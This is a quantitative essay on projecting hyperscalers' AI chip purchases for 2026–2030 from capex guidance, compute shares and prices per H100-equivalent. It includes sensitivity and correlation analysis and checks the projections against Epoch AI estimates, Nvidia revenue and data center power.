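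A shortage of power could lead companies to retire chips sooner. A megawatt of IT power can run about 680 H100s, or about 350 Vera Rubin GPUs that provide roughly 3,000 H100e. A company with no spare power could therefore more than quadruple the compute at a site by replacing H100s that still work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the price of the new chips and on whether the building can cool them.

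It seems reasonable to assume no chip retirements in 2026 and 2027. Epoch AI makes that assumption for CoreWeave in 2026 because demand for older GPUs remains strong. A projection to 2030 should test chip lifetimes of both four and six years, especially one with slowing spending growth.

### When power or buildings are late

Lee and Greenbaum call a widening gap between spending and working compute "elongation". The causes they list include waits for grid connections and permits, a shortage of specialized workers, and long delivery times for transformers, turbines and cooling systems. The effect on capex depends on whether the chips have already arrived.

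Suppose that a company plans to buy 3 million H100e for $60 billion, spread evenly over the year, with a lag of one quarter. A building meant for the third quarter's chips then slips into the next year:

| Outcome | Capex on AI hardware | H100e bought | Of these, working at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building on time | $60 billion | 3.0 million | 2.25 million |
| Chips arrive and wait | $60 billion | 3.0 million | 1.5 million |
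| Company postpones the chips | $45 billion | 2.25 million | 1.5 million |

The company has the same working compute either way, but the delay shows up in capex only if the company postpones buying the chips. In that case, $15 billion moves into the next year's budget, and a forecaster who compares the two years will overestimate how fast the company's plans are growing. If the company instead buys the chips on time and holds them until the building opens, they can start work soon afterward, so working compute briefly grows faster than purchases.

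Microsoft's lower guidance in October reflected postponed spending. Smaller cloud companies have also had to delay their targets. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) reports that one of them, IREN, pushed its target of more than $4 billion in annualized AI cloud revenue into 2027. IREN brought in $200 million in its latest quarter, or $800 million at an annual rate.

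Cloud revenue is a poor way to detect these delays. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48% in the same quarter, faster than expected. Microsoft attributed part of this to getting more work out of its existing GPUs and CPUs and to higher revenue per unit of AI output.

Chip sales are better evidence of working compute over a longer period. Epoch AI points out that customers may stockpile chips for a while to secure their supply, but can't afford to do so indefinitely. If many data centers stayed without power, chip sales would eventually fall. Continued strong sales therefore suggest that most chips bought a few quarters earlier are now in use, but they are weak evidence about the chips sold most recently.

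In Lee and Greenbaum's base case, bottlenecks delay the buildout without making it much smaller, and in April 2026 the industry was closer to that case than to a crisis. The greater danger is that many projects stall at once, which would make investors doubt the demand for AI and lead companies to cut their plans. Assuming a longer lag would then not be enough to correct a projection, because some of the spending in the guidance would never happen.

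## A worked projection for 2026 and 2027 and its sensitivity to each assumption

The quickest projection assumes that every company spends the same share of its capex on AI hardware and pays the same price for compute. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft guide to about $730 billion of capex for 2026. If they spend 55% of that on AI hardware at $20,000 per H100e, they add about 20 million H100e. At the H100's rated 8-bit speed, this comes to 4 × 10²² operations a second.

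Other defensible inputs give very different results. A 45% share at $26,000 per H100e gives 12.6 million H100e, and a 65% share at $14,000 gives 34 million. Using a separate share and price for each company removes most of that range.

### The projection for 2026

The first table gives the inputs for each company. "Disclosed" means the company published the figure, "estimated" means it rests on outside evidence, and "assumed" means it is mostly judgment. Where earlier sections gave a range, the table uses the midpoint.

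| Company | Capex, 2026 | Adjustment | Compute share | Custom chips' share of AI hardware spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion (disclosed) | The low compute share allows for warehouses | 35% (estimated) | 30% (assumed) |
| Alphabet | $200 billion (disclosed) | None | 50% (estimated) | 60% (estimated) |
| Meta | $140 billion (disclosed) | None | 52.5% (assumed) | 0% (assumed) |
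| Microsoft | $170 billion (disclosed) | None | 60% (estimated) | 0% (assumed) |
| Oracle | $65 billion (estimated) | Fiscal year to calendar year | 70% (estimated) | 0% (assumed) |

The estimated prices per H100e, including server and network, are $19,400 for Nvidia systems, $11,000 for TPUs and $14,000 for Trainium. Meta and Microsoft have custom chips, but too few to change the result much.

Oracle's capex is the least certain dollar figure. Futurum's *AI Capex 2026* (2026) gave $50 billion in February, and the subtraction from FactSet's total gave about $90 billion including customer prepayments. DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) reports an August forecast by the research firm TrendForce of $886.7 billion for nine cloud companies, with the five American ones accounting for nearly 90%. Subtracting the other four American companies' July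 guidance from the American share leaves about $65 billion for Oracle. An error of one percentage point in the 90% share would change this estimate by about $9 billion.

The split at Alphabet also draws on TrendForce. According to I-Connect007's *Top Eight CSPs' CapEx to Surpass $710B in 2026*, about 78% of the AI servers Google adds this year use TPUs. If TPUs are also 78% of the chips, they account for about 62% of the spending, because a TPUv7 system costs roughly $25,600 per chip and a GB300 system $56,000. At AWS, nearly 60% of AI servers use GPUs. Trainium's share of the spending there is probably below the remaining 40% for the same reason, so 30% seems a fair guess.

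For Alphabet, the calculation then runs as follows:

- AI hardware: $200 billion × 50% = $100 billion
- TPUs: $60 billion ÷ $11,000 = 5.5 million H100e
- Nvidia systems: $40 billion ÷ $19,400 = 2.1 million H100e
- Total: 7.5 million H100e, at an average of $13,300

| Company | AI hardware | Average price per H100e | New H100e | 8-bit operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $77 billion | $17,400 | 4.4 million | 0.9 × 10²² |
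| Alphabet | $100 billion | $13,300 | 7.5 million | 1.5 × 10²² |
| Meta | $73.5 billion | $19,400 | 3.8 million | 0.7 × 10²² |
| Microsoft | $102 billion | $19,400 | 5.3 million | 1.0 × 10²² |
| Oracle | $45.5 billion | $19,400 | 2.3 million | 0.5 × 10²² |
| All five | $398 billion | $17,100 | 23.3 million | 4.6 × 10²² |

Without Oracle, the total is 21.0 million H100e, close to the 20 million from the quick version. The agreement is partly luck, because two errors in the quick version nearly cancel. It used a compute share of 55% and an average price of $20,000, but the four companies' combined share is 48% and their average price is $16,800. Correcting only the share would give 17.6 million, which is further from 21.0 million than the uncorrected estimate.

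Alphabet gets 32% of the new compute for 25% of the hardware spending. Microsoft spends slightly more than Alphabet on AI hardware but gets 30% less compute, at least when measured in H100e.

At the end of 2025, the five companies owned about 14 million H100e (71% of roughly 20 million). Adding their 2026 purchases gives about 37.5 million at the end of 2026. About 33 million of these are working by then if chips start work 7 weeks after they enter capex, or about 29 million if they take 13 weeks.

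The sum of 37.5 million probably counts some chips twice. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 includes chips that Nvidia had sold by December, and hyperscalers may have recorded some of those in 2026. Chip sellers worldwide shipped about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of sales by chip designer. If assembly and shipping take six weeks, the overlap for the five companies is about 1.5 million H100e, or 4% of the sum.

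### Scaling to the world

The simplest way to get a world total is to divide the five companies' 23.3 million H100e by their share of new compute. An earlier section estimated that share at about 74% if the world's stock quadrupled between early 2024 and the end of 2025. That gives 31.5 million H100e for 2026.

Total spending on data centers gives a similar share. IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026) reports that Dell'Oro, a market research firm, expects world data center capex of more than $1 trillion in 2026. The five companies' capex, counting only the AWS part of Amazon's, is about $730 billion, so their share is at most 73%. Dell'Oro's total includes ordinary data centers, where the hyperscalers' share may differ.

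For 2026, a lower share of 70% seems reasonable, with a range of 65–74%. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia told investors that customers other than the five largest led its data center growth in the quarter ending in January. Anthropic is also acquiring TPUs through outside investors. At a 70% share, the world adds about 33 million H100e in 2026, with a range of 31.5 million to 36 million.

Chinese chips hardly affect the projection. ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu account for over 10% of the capex in TrendForce's August forecast, but Huawei supplied only about 3% of the H100 equivalents in Voronoi's chart.

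TrendForce's estimate of AI server revenue gives a lower world total. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports about $479 billion for 2026, which buys 28 million H100e at $17,100 each. But that price includes the network between racks, which server revenue probably leaves out, so the true number should be higher. If the revenue figure does include the network, the compute shares in the first table are too high, because the five companies would be buying 83% of the world's AI servers.

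### Spending scenarios for 2027

For 2027, the companies have said only that spending will grow, so the capex figure has to come from outside forecasts. The forecasts cover different groups of companies:

| Forecast for 2027 | Companies | Capex | Growth from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | Four | $1 trillion | 37% |
| Wall Street consensus, September | Five | $1.1 trillion | 38% |
| Goldman Sachs strategists, September | Five | $1.2 trillion | 51% |
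| TrendForce, October | Nine | $1.53 trillion | 60% |

The consensus and Goldman Sachs figures come from Al-Eqtisadiah's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026), and their growth rates use the $795 billion in the first table as the 2026 base. *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reports an S&P Global Ratings forecast that adds SpaceX to the five. Much of the gap between $1 trillion and $1.53 trillion is spending by Oracle and the four Chinese companies, rather than disagreement about the same companies.

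The projection for 2027 uses three scenarios for the five companies' combined capital expenditure: $950 billion, $1.1 trillion and $1.27 trillion. The lowest assumes 20% growth, which would be disappointing after Alphabet promised a significant increase. The highest applies TrendForce's 60% growth rate.

The other inputs are assumptions. The compute share rises from 50% to 52% because Microsoft's new lease accounting raises its share and slower growth reduces the need for construction. A dollar buys 1.2 times as much compute as in 2026, which lowers the average price to $14,200 per H100e. The 1.2 figure is the earlier estimate for Nvidia systems, and applying it to TPUs and Trainium is a guess.

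In the central scenario, the five companies spend $572 billion on AI hardware and add about 40 million H100e, or 8 × 10²² operations a second. That is 1.7 times the 2026 figure. The next table shows all three scenarios, first with the same price throughout and then with a price that depends on spending:

| Scenario | Capex | New H100e at $14,200 | Linked price | New H100e at the linked price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
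| Low | $950 billion | 34.8 million | $13,100 | 37.7 million |
| Central | $1.1 trillion | 40.2 million | $14,200 | 40.2 million |
| High | $1.27 trillion | 46.5 million | $15,500 | 42.6 million |

The linked version is more realistic. TrendForce raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60% and, according to EconoTimes, attributed the increase to more expensive servers, component shortages and advance payments to suppliers. None of these adds chips in 2027, and the advance payments may be for equipment that arrives later.

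In the same forecast, AI server revenue grows 92% in 2027 and shipments grow almost 36%, so revenue per server rises about 41%. Compute purchases would grow 36% if that whole increase were inflation and 92% if it all paid for proportionally faster servers. The central scenario's 73% is in the upper half of that range, which makes sense because Rubin racks are much faster than the Blackwell racks they replace.

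Memory costs could push the price above $14,200. High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips use, could cost 70–140% more in 2027, according to TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026). On Bernstein's late-2025 figures, that would add 4–9% to the price of a GB200 system if sellers passed on only their added cost, and 17–34% if Nvidia also earned its usual margin on that cost. The gain of 1.2 already allows for a price rise of about 10%.

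If the five companies' share of new compute stays at 70%, the world adds about 57 million H100e in 2027, bringing the total sold since 2022 to about 111 million. Dean forecast in April 2025 that the world would have 100 million by the end of 2027, starting from 10 million and growing by a factor of 2.25 each year.

### Changing one input at a time

The next table ranks the inputs by how much each one changes the 2026 total of 23.3 million when it varies over its plausible range and the others stay at their central values.

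| Input | Range | New H100e, 2026 | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute share, all five companies together | Low to high end of each company's range | 20.6–26.0 million | 5.4 million |
| Price of Nvidia systems, per H100e | $17,200–21,400 | 21.8–25.4 million | 3.6 million |
| Price of TPU systems, per H100e | $9,000–12,000 | 22.9–24.5 million | 1.7 million |
| Oracle's capex | $50–90 billion | 22.8–24.2 million | 1.4 million |
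| The other four companies' capex | 3% below to 3% above guidance | 22.7–24.0 million | 1.3 million |
| Rubin's 8-bit speed | 8.4–12.6 H100e | 23.3–24.5 million | 1.2 million |
| Custom chips' share of spending | Alphabet 50–70%, Amazon 20–40% | 22.8–23.9 million | 1.1 million |
| Price of Trainium systems, per H100e | $10,300–16,000 | 23.1–23.9 million | 0.8 million |

The ranking reflects how uncertain each input is and how much spending it affects. A 1% error in every company's capex changes the answer as much as a 1% error in every compute share. Capex is near the middle of the table only because companies publish it and most of the year is over.

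The 3% range for capex is based on a recent shortfall at Microsoft. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company spent $45.2 billion in July–September after forecasting more than $50 billion, a shortfall of about 10%. If all four companies spent 10% less than forecast in the fourth quarter, their total for the year would fall by about 3%. The uncertainty was larger in January. Using that month's guidance for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, with the same shares and prices, would lower the projection by 1.6 million H100e.

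The range for Nvidia's price reflects uncertainty about Blackwell's price and Rubin's share of spending. At the low end, Blackwell costs $19,000 per H100e and Rubin accounts for 20% of spending, while the high-end figures are $22,000 and 5%. The range is wide enough to include the discount that the largest buyers get.

The table omits delay because it affects when chips start working, not how many a company buys. But delay is one of the largest uncertainties in the working stock at year-end. Lengthening the lag from 7 to 13 weeks reduces that stock by about 3.5 million H100e, more than moving every compute share from the middle to the bottom of its range does.

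### Random draws and linked inputs

Changing one input at a time doesn't show how likely it is that several are wrong at once, so forecasters usually run a Monte Carlo simulation. Each trial picks a random value for every input from its range and calculates the result. After thousands of trials, the median result is the central estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles mark a 90% interval. Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Owners* reports its estimates in this form.

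An interval covers only the uncertainties the forecaster put into the simulation. For example, Epoch AI used 10,000 draws to estimate that CoreWeave added 237,000–258,000 GPUs in 2025. The model varies Nvidia's chip counts, the deployment lag and the power each Blackwell GPU needs, but it always assumes that CoreWeave's reported megawatts are IT power. If the megawatts were total facility power, the true number of GPUs could easily fall below the interval.

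A subtler problem is that most simple simulations draw each input independently, when many of the inputs have a common cause. The five compute shares show how much this matters. Moving one company's share to the end of its range changes the total by 0.63 million H100e for Amazon, 0.75 million for Alphabet, 0.54 million for Meta, 0.44 million for Microsoft and 0.34 million for Oracle. If the errors were independent, some would cancel, and the combined uncertainty would be:

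√(0.63² + 0.75² + 0.54² + 0.44² + 0.34²) = 1.25 million

But the shares all depend on the same guess about how much server spending is for AI. If that guess is wrong, every share is wrong in the same direction, and the errors add up to 2.7 million. Drawing the shares independently would make the interval less than half as wide as it should be.

Capex and price are also linked, but here independent draws make the interval too wide. When memory gets more expensive, companies raise their budgets and pay more per H100e, and the two effects on the number of chips partly cancel. Suppose that AI hardware costs 20% more in 2027 than the central scenario assumes:

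| Response | Capex | New H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets stay the same | $1.1 trillion | 33.5 million |
| Companies cover half the increase | $1.16 trillion | 36.9 million |
| Companies buy the chips they had planned | $1.21 trillion | 40.2 million |

If the simulation drew hardware prices and budgets independently, some trials would also combine expensive hardware with a shrinking budget, or cheap hardware with a record budget. Both combinations are possible, but they should occur less often than independent draws would produce them.

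For a formula made of multiplication and division, a forecaster can estimate the effect without a computer. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of an input's natural logarithm, which is roughly its percentage uncertainty. If capex (C) and price (P) have a correlation of *ρ* and the compute share (S) is independent of both, then for the number of H100e:

σ² = σ_C² + σ_S² + σ_P² − 2ρ σ_C σ_P

If the 90% ranges for 2027 are $950 billion to $1.27 trillion for capex, 46–58% for the compute share, and $11,000–18,000 for the price per H100e, the values of σ are 0.088, 0.070 and 0.150, respectively.

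| Relationship between capex and price | ρ | 90% interval for new H100e, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| They rise and fall together | 0.6 | 32–51 million |
| Independent | 0 | 30–55 million |
| Cheaper chips lead to much larger budgets | −0.6 | 28–58 million |

The correlation of 0.6 between capex and price is an assumption, but a positive sign seems right for 2027. More expensive components raise both capex and price, and so does a rush of demand when chips are scarce. A company with a fixed compute target would also cut its budget if chips got cheaper. A negative correlation would require total spending to rise when prices fall, which is more likely over several years than within one.

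A simulation can include these links by drawing the common cause first. Each trial would start with a memory price, calculate the hardware price from it, and then set how much of the price increase companies add to their budgets. It would also draw AI's part of server spending once and use that value for all five compute shares.

The size of the memory effect is uncertain. TrendForce expects contract prices for server memory to rise about 270% in 2026, after a 64% rise in the second half of 2025, which would make them about six times as high as in mid-2025. Those increases are plausible, but its estimates that memory will take 47% of large cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027 are hard to believe. Servers and networking together take only about 62% of Alphabet's capex, so memory alone could not take 68% without a drastic change in what the company buys. On TrendForce's capex forecast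 at the time, 68% would be about $940 billion. Gartner (2026) expects worldwide memory spending of somewhat more than $1 trillion in 2027, which would leave little for phones, laptops and other companies' servers.

TrendForce's figures are better used as evidence that capex and price are strongly linked. TrendForce also notes that cloud companies could respond by putting less memory in each system. That would help maintain the number of H100e they can afford, but each one would be less useful for running large models.

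Two companies' ranges can also overlap when one company is clearly ahead. Suppose Nvidia sold between 10 million and 14 million H100e in a year, and one customer got 20% and another 15%. Their ranges, 2.0–2.8 million and 1.5–2.1 million, overlap, but the first customer is ahead in every trial because both ranges come from the same uncertain total. Epoch AI gives this warning about comparing the intervals in its database.

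### Why the ranking changes over five years

Errors in a level, such as the compute share, affect every year by about the same percentage, but errors in a growth rate compound and become larger than level errors in a longer forecast.

To compare the two horizons, suppose that the central projection continues to 2030. From 2028, spending on AI hardware grows 20% a year and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute each year. That spending growth is a little above the baseline of Lee and Greenbaum, whose total for AI investment rises from $765 billion in 2026 to about $1.58 trillion in 2030 and grows 16% a year from 2028. If chips last six years, the five companies own about 387 million H100e at the end of 2030. The table shows how much each input changes this total, next to its effect on 2026 purchases:

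| Input | Range | Effect on 2026 purchases | Effect on the 2030 stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in spending from 2028 | 0–40% a year | none | −27% to +35% |
| Yearly gain in compute per dollar from 2028 | 1.15–1.45 times | none | −20% to +23% |
| Compute share, all years | As above | −12% to +12% | −11% to +11% |
| Price level of Nvidia systems, all years | As above | −6% to +9% | −6% to +9% |
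| Chip life | Four years instead of six | none | −9% |
| Capex of the four companies, all years | 3% below to 3% above | −3% to +3% | −3% to +3% |

The compute share drops from first to third, behind two inputs that have no effect on 2026. If spending grows 40% a year instead of 20%, the ratio of annual purchases to the central case rises 17% each year and reaches 1.6 by 2030.

Growth of 40% a year, the upper end of the spending range, would take the five companies' capex to about $3 trillion in 2030. That would be around 9% of today's US GDP, based on Epoch AI's figure of about 3% for each $1 trillion of AI capex. Epoch AI says rapid growth is not guaranteed to last beyond 2026, and thinks capex could more than double every year from that level only if AI began to accelerate economic growth dramatically. The Goldman Sachs strategists cited by Al-Eqtisadiah estimate that the companies will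 need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year in the coming years to break even on their spending. Zero growth seems more plausible than 40%, although neither is the most likely case.

Lee and Greenbaum call the useful life of AI chips the most influential assumption, while it ranks fifth in the table. The rankings differ mostly because they ask how much investment the buildout requires, and a shorter chip life means buying more replacements for the same amount of compute. A projection from capex starts with a given amount of spending and estimates how much compute it provides. In such a projection, chips bought by the end of 2026 are only about a tenth of everything the companies have bought by 2030, so retiring them early makes little difference.

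Chip life would matter more if spending growth slowed. With flat spending after 2027, a four-year chip life lowers the 2030 stock by 12% instead of 9%. Chip life could also affect spending, which the table holds fixed. In a separate cost model from Epoch AI, a one-gigawatt data center costs about $7 billion a year if its computing equipment lasts seven years, and about $13 billion if it lasts three. Companies would probably revise their budgets if their chips wore out or became obsolete in three years, so a forecast to 2030 should link chip life and spending growth instead of drawing them separately.

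## Checking a projection against independent counts

The method can be tested on 2025, but not yet on 2026, because nobody can count all the chips that hyperscalers buy in a year until it is over. In April 2025, Dean projected each company's gain, and Epoch AI has since estimated what the companies owned at the end of that year. Chip sellers' revenue and data centers' power provide two more checks, which also work on a year still in progress.

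### A test on 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI puts Meta at 2.3 million. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reports Epoch AI's totals for Microsoft (just under 3.5 million), Amazon (about 2.5 million) and Oracle (just over 1 million). These totals include chips from earlier years, but Dean projected the gain in one year, so that projection should be compared with yearly additions.

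The most direct way to get them is to add up four quarters of the acquisitions table that Epoch AI's *Records* describes. Epoch AI's published totals and shares also give approximate figures:

- Meta gained 1.5 million H100e, having started the year with 829,000.
- Nvidia sold about 9.8 million H100e. Epoch AI equates Oracle's 7–8% of Nvidia's chips in the first nine months with just over 500,000 H100e, which implies about 6.8 million for all customers. Voronoi gives 2.96 million for the fourth quarter.
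- Microsoft bought about 21% of Nvidia's total, or 2.1 million. AMD chips bring its gain to about 2.2 million.
- Amazon bought about 9%, or 0.9 million, and its 1.1 million Trainium2 chips add 0.7 million H100e.
- Google's gain is what remains. The world's stock tripled to about 20 million, and the five hyperscalers' share of it ended the year at 71%. If that share was 63–71% a year earlier, the five gained 9.4–10.0 million. Subtracting the other four, including about 0.7 million for Oracle, leaves 3.4–4.0 million.

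Dean also made a projection for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had announced about $30 billion of spending on AI servers. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's two large data centers in Memphis held about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Dean put the company's total at the start of that year at about 200,000.

| Company | Projected gain, 2025 | Gain from Epoch AI's estimates | Error in the projection |
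|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2.4 million | 2.2 million | 9% too high |
| Google | 2.2 million | 3.4–4.0 million | 35–45% too low |
| Amazon | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 38% too high |
| Meta | 1.6 million | 1.5 million | 8% too high |
| These four | 8.4 million | 8.7–9.3 million | 3–10% too low |
| xAI | 1.3 million | 0.35 million | almost four times too high |

The combined gain for the four hyperscalers is more reliable than the figures for each company because it depends mainly on world totals. In the individual figures, an error in Microsoft's or Amazon's gain produces an opposite error in Google's. Still, Google's gain was almost certainly larger than projected. Epoch AI estimates Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100e, with a confidence interval of 3.1 million to 4.5 million. Even at the bottom of that interval, the gain would be at least 2.5 million.

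The estimates leave out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which Epoch AI considers few compared with Google's and Amazon's. Counting them would bring the estimates for both companies slightly closer to the projection.

### Which input was wrong

The error could come from the capex figure, the compute share or the price. Capex is the easiest to check because companies report it, and Microsoft, Google and Meta all spent more in 2025 than the announced amounts Dean used.

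Amazon's figure has to come from industry totals. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $416 billion for 2025, and Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Buildout* gives about $437 billion. If both totals cover the same five companies, subtracting $307 billion for the other four leaves $109–130 billion for Amazon.

Share and price are harder to separate. A company that got few H100e per dollar of capex may have spent little on AI hardware or paid a lot for it, and a chip count fits either explanation. The last two columns below show what each input would have to be if the other matched the projection:

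| Company | Capex, announced and actual | Projected share and price | Share needed at the projected price | Price needed at the projected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $80 billion, $110 billion | 70%, $23,000 | 46% | $35,000 |
| Google | $75 billion, $90 billion | 58%, $20,000 | 76–89% | $13,000–15,400 |
| Amazon | $100 billion, $109–130 billion | 48%, $22,000 | 27–32% | $33,000–39,000 |
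| Meta | $65 billion, $72 billion | 54%, $22,000 | 45% | $26,000 |

At Microsoft, the main problem must have been the assumed share of capex spent on AI. Blackwell systems cost $19,000–22,000 per H100e including their network, so an average cost of $35,000 per H100e is implausible for 2025. The same reasoning applies to Amazon, which also spends capex on warehouses and ordinary servers, leaving less for AI.

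The projection for Google had the wrong price. AI systems could not have taken 76–89% of Google's capex, because only about 60% of its technical infrastructure spending went to servers. The projected share of 58% seems about right, since Google's TPU and Nvidia systems together cost an estimated $46–54 billion, or 51–60% of its capex. But Dean expected Google to pay almost as much per H100e as the other companies in 2025, even though it had paid about 40% less in 2024.

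Meta could fit either explanation. A somewhat lower share seems more likely, since $26,000 is also above the price of Blackwell systems.

### How errors can cancel

Dean's projection for Microsoft was only 9% too high because its capex figure was too low and its AI server share was too high, and these errors nearly canceled. Dean assumed that 70% of $80 billion in capex, or $56 billion, would go to AI servers. At the projected price, Microsoft spent about $51 billion on them, or 46% of its actual capex of $110 billion. Correcting the capex figure alone would have raised the projection to 3.3 million H100e, which is 50% too high.

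Different definitions may explain some of this. Dean describes the $80 billion as AI spending, while the $110 billion is all of Microsoft's capex, so the share should be higher for the $80 billion. Microsoft's fiscal year also ends in June, so the two figures may cover different months. A forecaster who applied the 70% to total capex for a later year would repeat the error without the mistake that had hidden it.

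Errors also cancel between companies. The projected total for the four hyperscalers was at most 10% too low, although the projected gain was far too low for Google and far too high for Amazon. The projection would be good enough for studying the industry as a whole, but not for determining which company has the most compute.

The global projection has a similar problem. Dean expected 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, only 10% below Epoch AI's 20 million. But Dean's projection started the year at 8.5 million, while Epoch AI's estimate was about 6.7 million, so the projected increase was 9.5 million instead of 13.3 million, or 29% too low. Comparing only the year-end totals would hide most of that shortfall.

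*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, found compute growth mostly on pace. That is a fair verdict on the overall trend, but it doesn't validate the shares and prices assumed for individual companies.

A forecaster can catch some inconsistencies before outside data are available. In Dean's forecast, four hyperscalers and xAI gain 9.7 million H100e in 2025, out of world production of 11 million. That leaves 12% of production for Oracle, CoreWeave, China and everyone else, who held about 36% of the world's compute at the start of the year in the same forecast. Either the projected gains were too high in total or projected world production was too low. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the production figure was the larger error.

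### The check from chip sellers' revenue

Nvidia reports its data center revenue every quarter and sometimes says how much of it comes from its largest buyers. Analysts have estimated how those buyers divide their part. Epoch AI combines these sources, starting with shares of Nvidia's total revenue. About 88% of that revenue came from data centers in 2024, and hyperscalers have little use for the rest, so dividing by 0.88 gives each company's share of data center revenue. Epoch AI then adjusts the shares for 2025:

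| Company | Share of total revenue, through 2024 | Share of data center revenue, through 2024 | Share of data center revenue, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.5% | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 7% | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 7% | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | 4.7% | 5% | 7–8% |

Nvidia's statements constrain the total, but they don't always cover the same companies. In mid-2025, Nvidia said "large cloud service providers" made up about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI takes this group to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, without Meta. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia said its top five customers, including Meta, made up slightly over half. The hyperscalers' share therefore declined, which a reader would miss by assuming that both statements covered the same companies.

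Figures about Nvidia's largest customers can also mislead. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, an earlier forecast on LessWrong, mentions the common claim that four customers provided 46% of Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI finds the customer shares in regulatory filings unhelpful for this purpose because they generally refer to direct buyers, including the firms that assemble servers.

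Converting revenue into a number of chips also requires a price. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had sold about $90 billion of accelerators since the start of 2022, equivalent to roughly 3 million H100s. It put the price of an H100 at $20,000–40,000, so the price alone made the number of H100s uncertain by a factor of two. If a projection and a revenue check use the same wrong price, comparing their chip counts will not reveal the error. It is therefore safer to compare the two in dollars before converting either to H100e.

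The 2026 projection in the previous section can be checked this way. In it, the five companies spend about $315 billion on Nvidia systems:

- Nvidia supplies somewhere between 67% and 95% of the value of such a system. At 80%, it would receive $252 billion.
- Nvidia's data center revenue was about $197 billion in the two quarters ending in October 2026, or $394 billion at an annual rate.
- If the five companies account for 53% of that, the share Epoch AI uses for the quarter ending in January, they pay Nvidia $209 billion a year.

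The companies' payments are 17% below what the projection requires. Lowering their purchases of Nvidia systems by 17% would reduce the projection from 23.3 million H100e to 20.5 million, about the same result as setting every compute share to the bottom of its range.

The projection treats AMD's GPUs as Nvidia's, which can explain a few percentage points of the gap. The gap would also shrink to 6% if the five companies' share of Nvidia's revenue had risen to 60%. But hyperscalers often record a server after Nvidia has booked the sale, so their 2026 capex includes some purchases from earlier periods, when Nvidia's sales were smaller. On balance, the compute shares in the projection are probably too high, and a figure of 20–22 million seems more likely than 23.3 million.

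### Where the revenue check depends on capex

This check is less independent for individual companies than for the five together, because Epoch AI used capex to divide the revenue among them. It chose shares for Microsoft, Meta and Oracle in a ratio of roughly 3:2:1, in line with their capex, then raised Oracle's because so much of its capex goes to equipment. It also raised Meta's share from 11% to about 13%, partly to fit Meta's capex.

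Capex even affects the estimates for Google and Amazon. Epoch AI rules out a much larger share for either company partly because that would leave Microsoft and Meta with too little to match their spending.

The adjustment changes Meta's result in the 2025 test. At the original 11%, Meta's gain would have been about 1.3 million H100e, and Dean's projection would have been almost 25% too high instead of 8% too high.

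Nvidia's revenue and its statements about its largest buyers are independent of the buyers' capex figures. A forecaster should therefore check the combined total for the five hyperscalers first and give less weight to agreement for any single company.

### The check from power

Every accelerator needs electricity, so a projection also implies an amount of new data center power. The conversion uses H100e per megawatt of IT power, which depends on the chips:

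| Chips | H100e per megawatt of IT power |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's rented compute, end of 2024 | about 670 |
| OpenAI's rented compute, end of 2025 | about 890 |
| Stargate campus in Abilene, March 2026 | 864 |
| CoreWeave's whole fleet, end of 2025 | about 920 |
| CoreWeave's additions during 2025 | about 1,090 |
| GB200 systems, from their rated speed and power | about 1,220 |

Epoch AI checked its CoreWeave estimate against the Abilene ratio of 864 H100e per megawatt. CoreWeave had 850 megawatts at the end of 2025, which at that ratio gives 734,000 H100e, 6% below the 781,000 that Epoch AI had estimated from individual chip types. The close match is a little lucky. CoreWeave still had many H100s, which provide fewer H100e per megawatt than Abilene's newer chips, but Abilene's ratio is itself well below the GB200's rating, perhaps because the site was not yet using all its power capacity.

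The ratio for new chips is the right one for converting a year's purchases into power. At 1,090 H100e per megawatt, Dean's projected gain of 1.3 million H100e for xAI would have needed about 1.2 gigawatts of new IT power in 2025. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, added only 0.49 gigawatts that year. Such a comparison would have raised doubts about xAI's announced spending well before the year ended.

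The 2026 projection's mix of Blackwell, Rubin and custom chips averages about 1,300 H100e per megawatt, assuming Trainium needs about as much power per H100e as Blackwell. At that rate, the five companies' 23.3 million H100e would need about 18 gigawatts, roughly twice what their 2025 purchases needed. Creative Strategies cites industry estimates that the data center capacity needed for new GPUs would also double, from 6 gigawatts in 2025 to 12 in 2026.

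Only the growth rates are comparable. At CoreWeave's ratio, the world's 13.3 million new H100e in 2025 would have needed about 12 gigawatts of IT power. That is twice the 6 gigawatts in that estimate, which probably uses a narrower definition. The lower total of 20.5 million H100e would increase power needs about 1.8 times, so we can't tell from this check which version of the projection is better.

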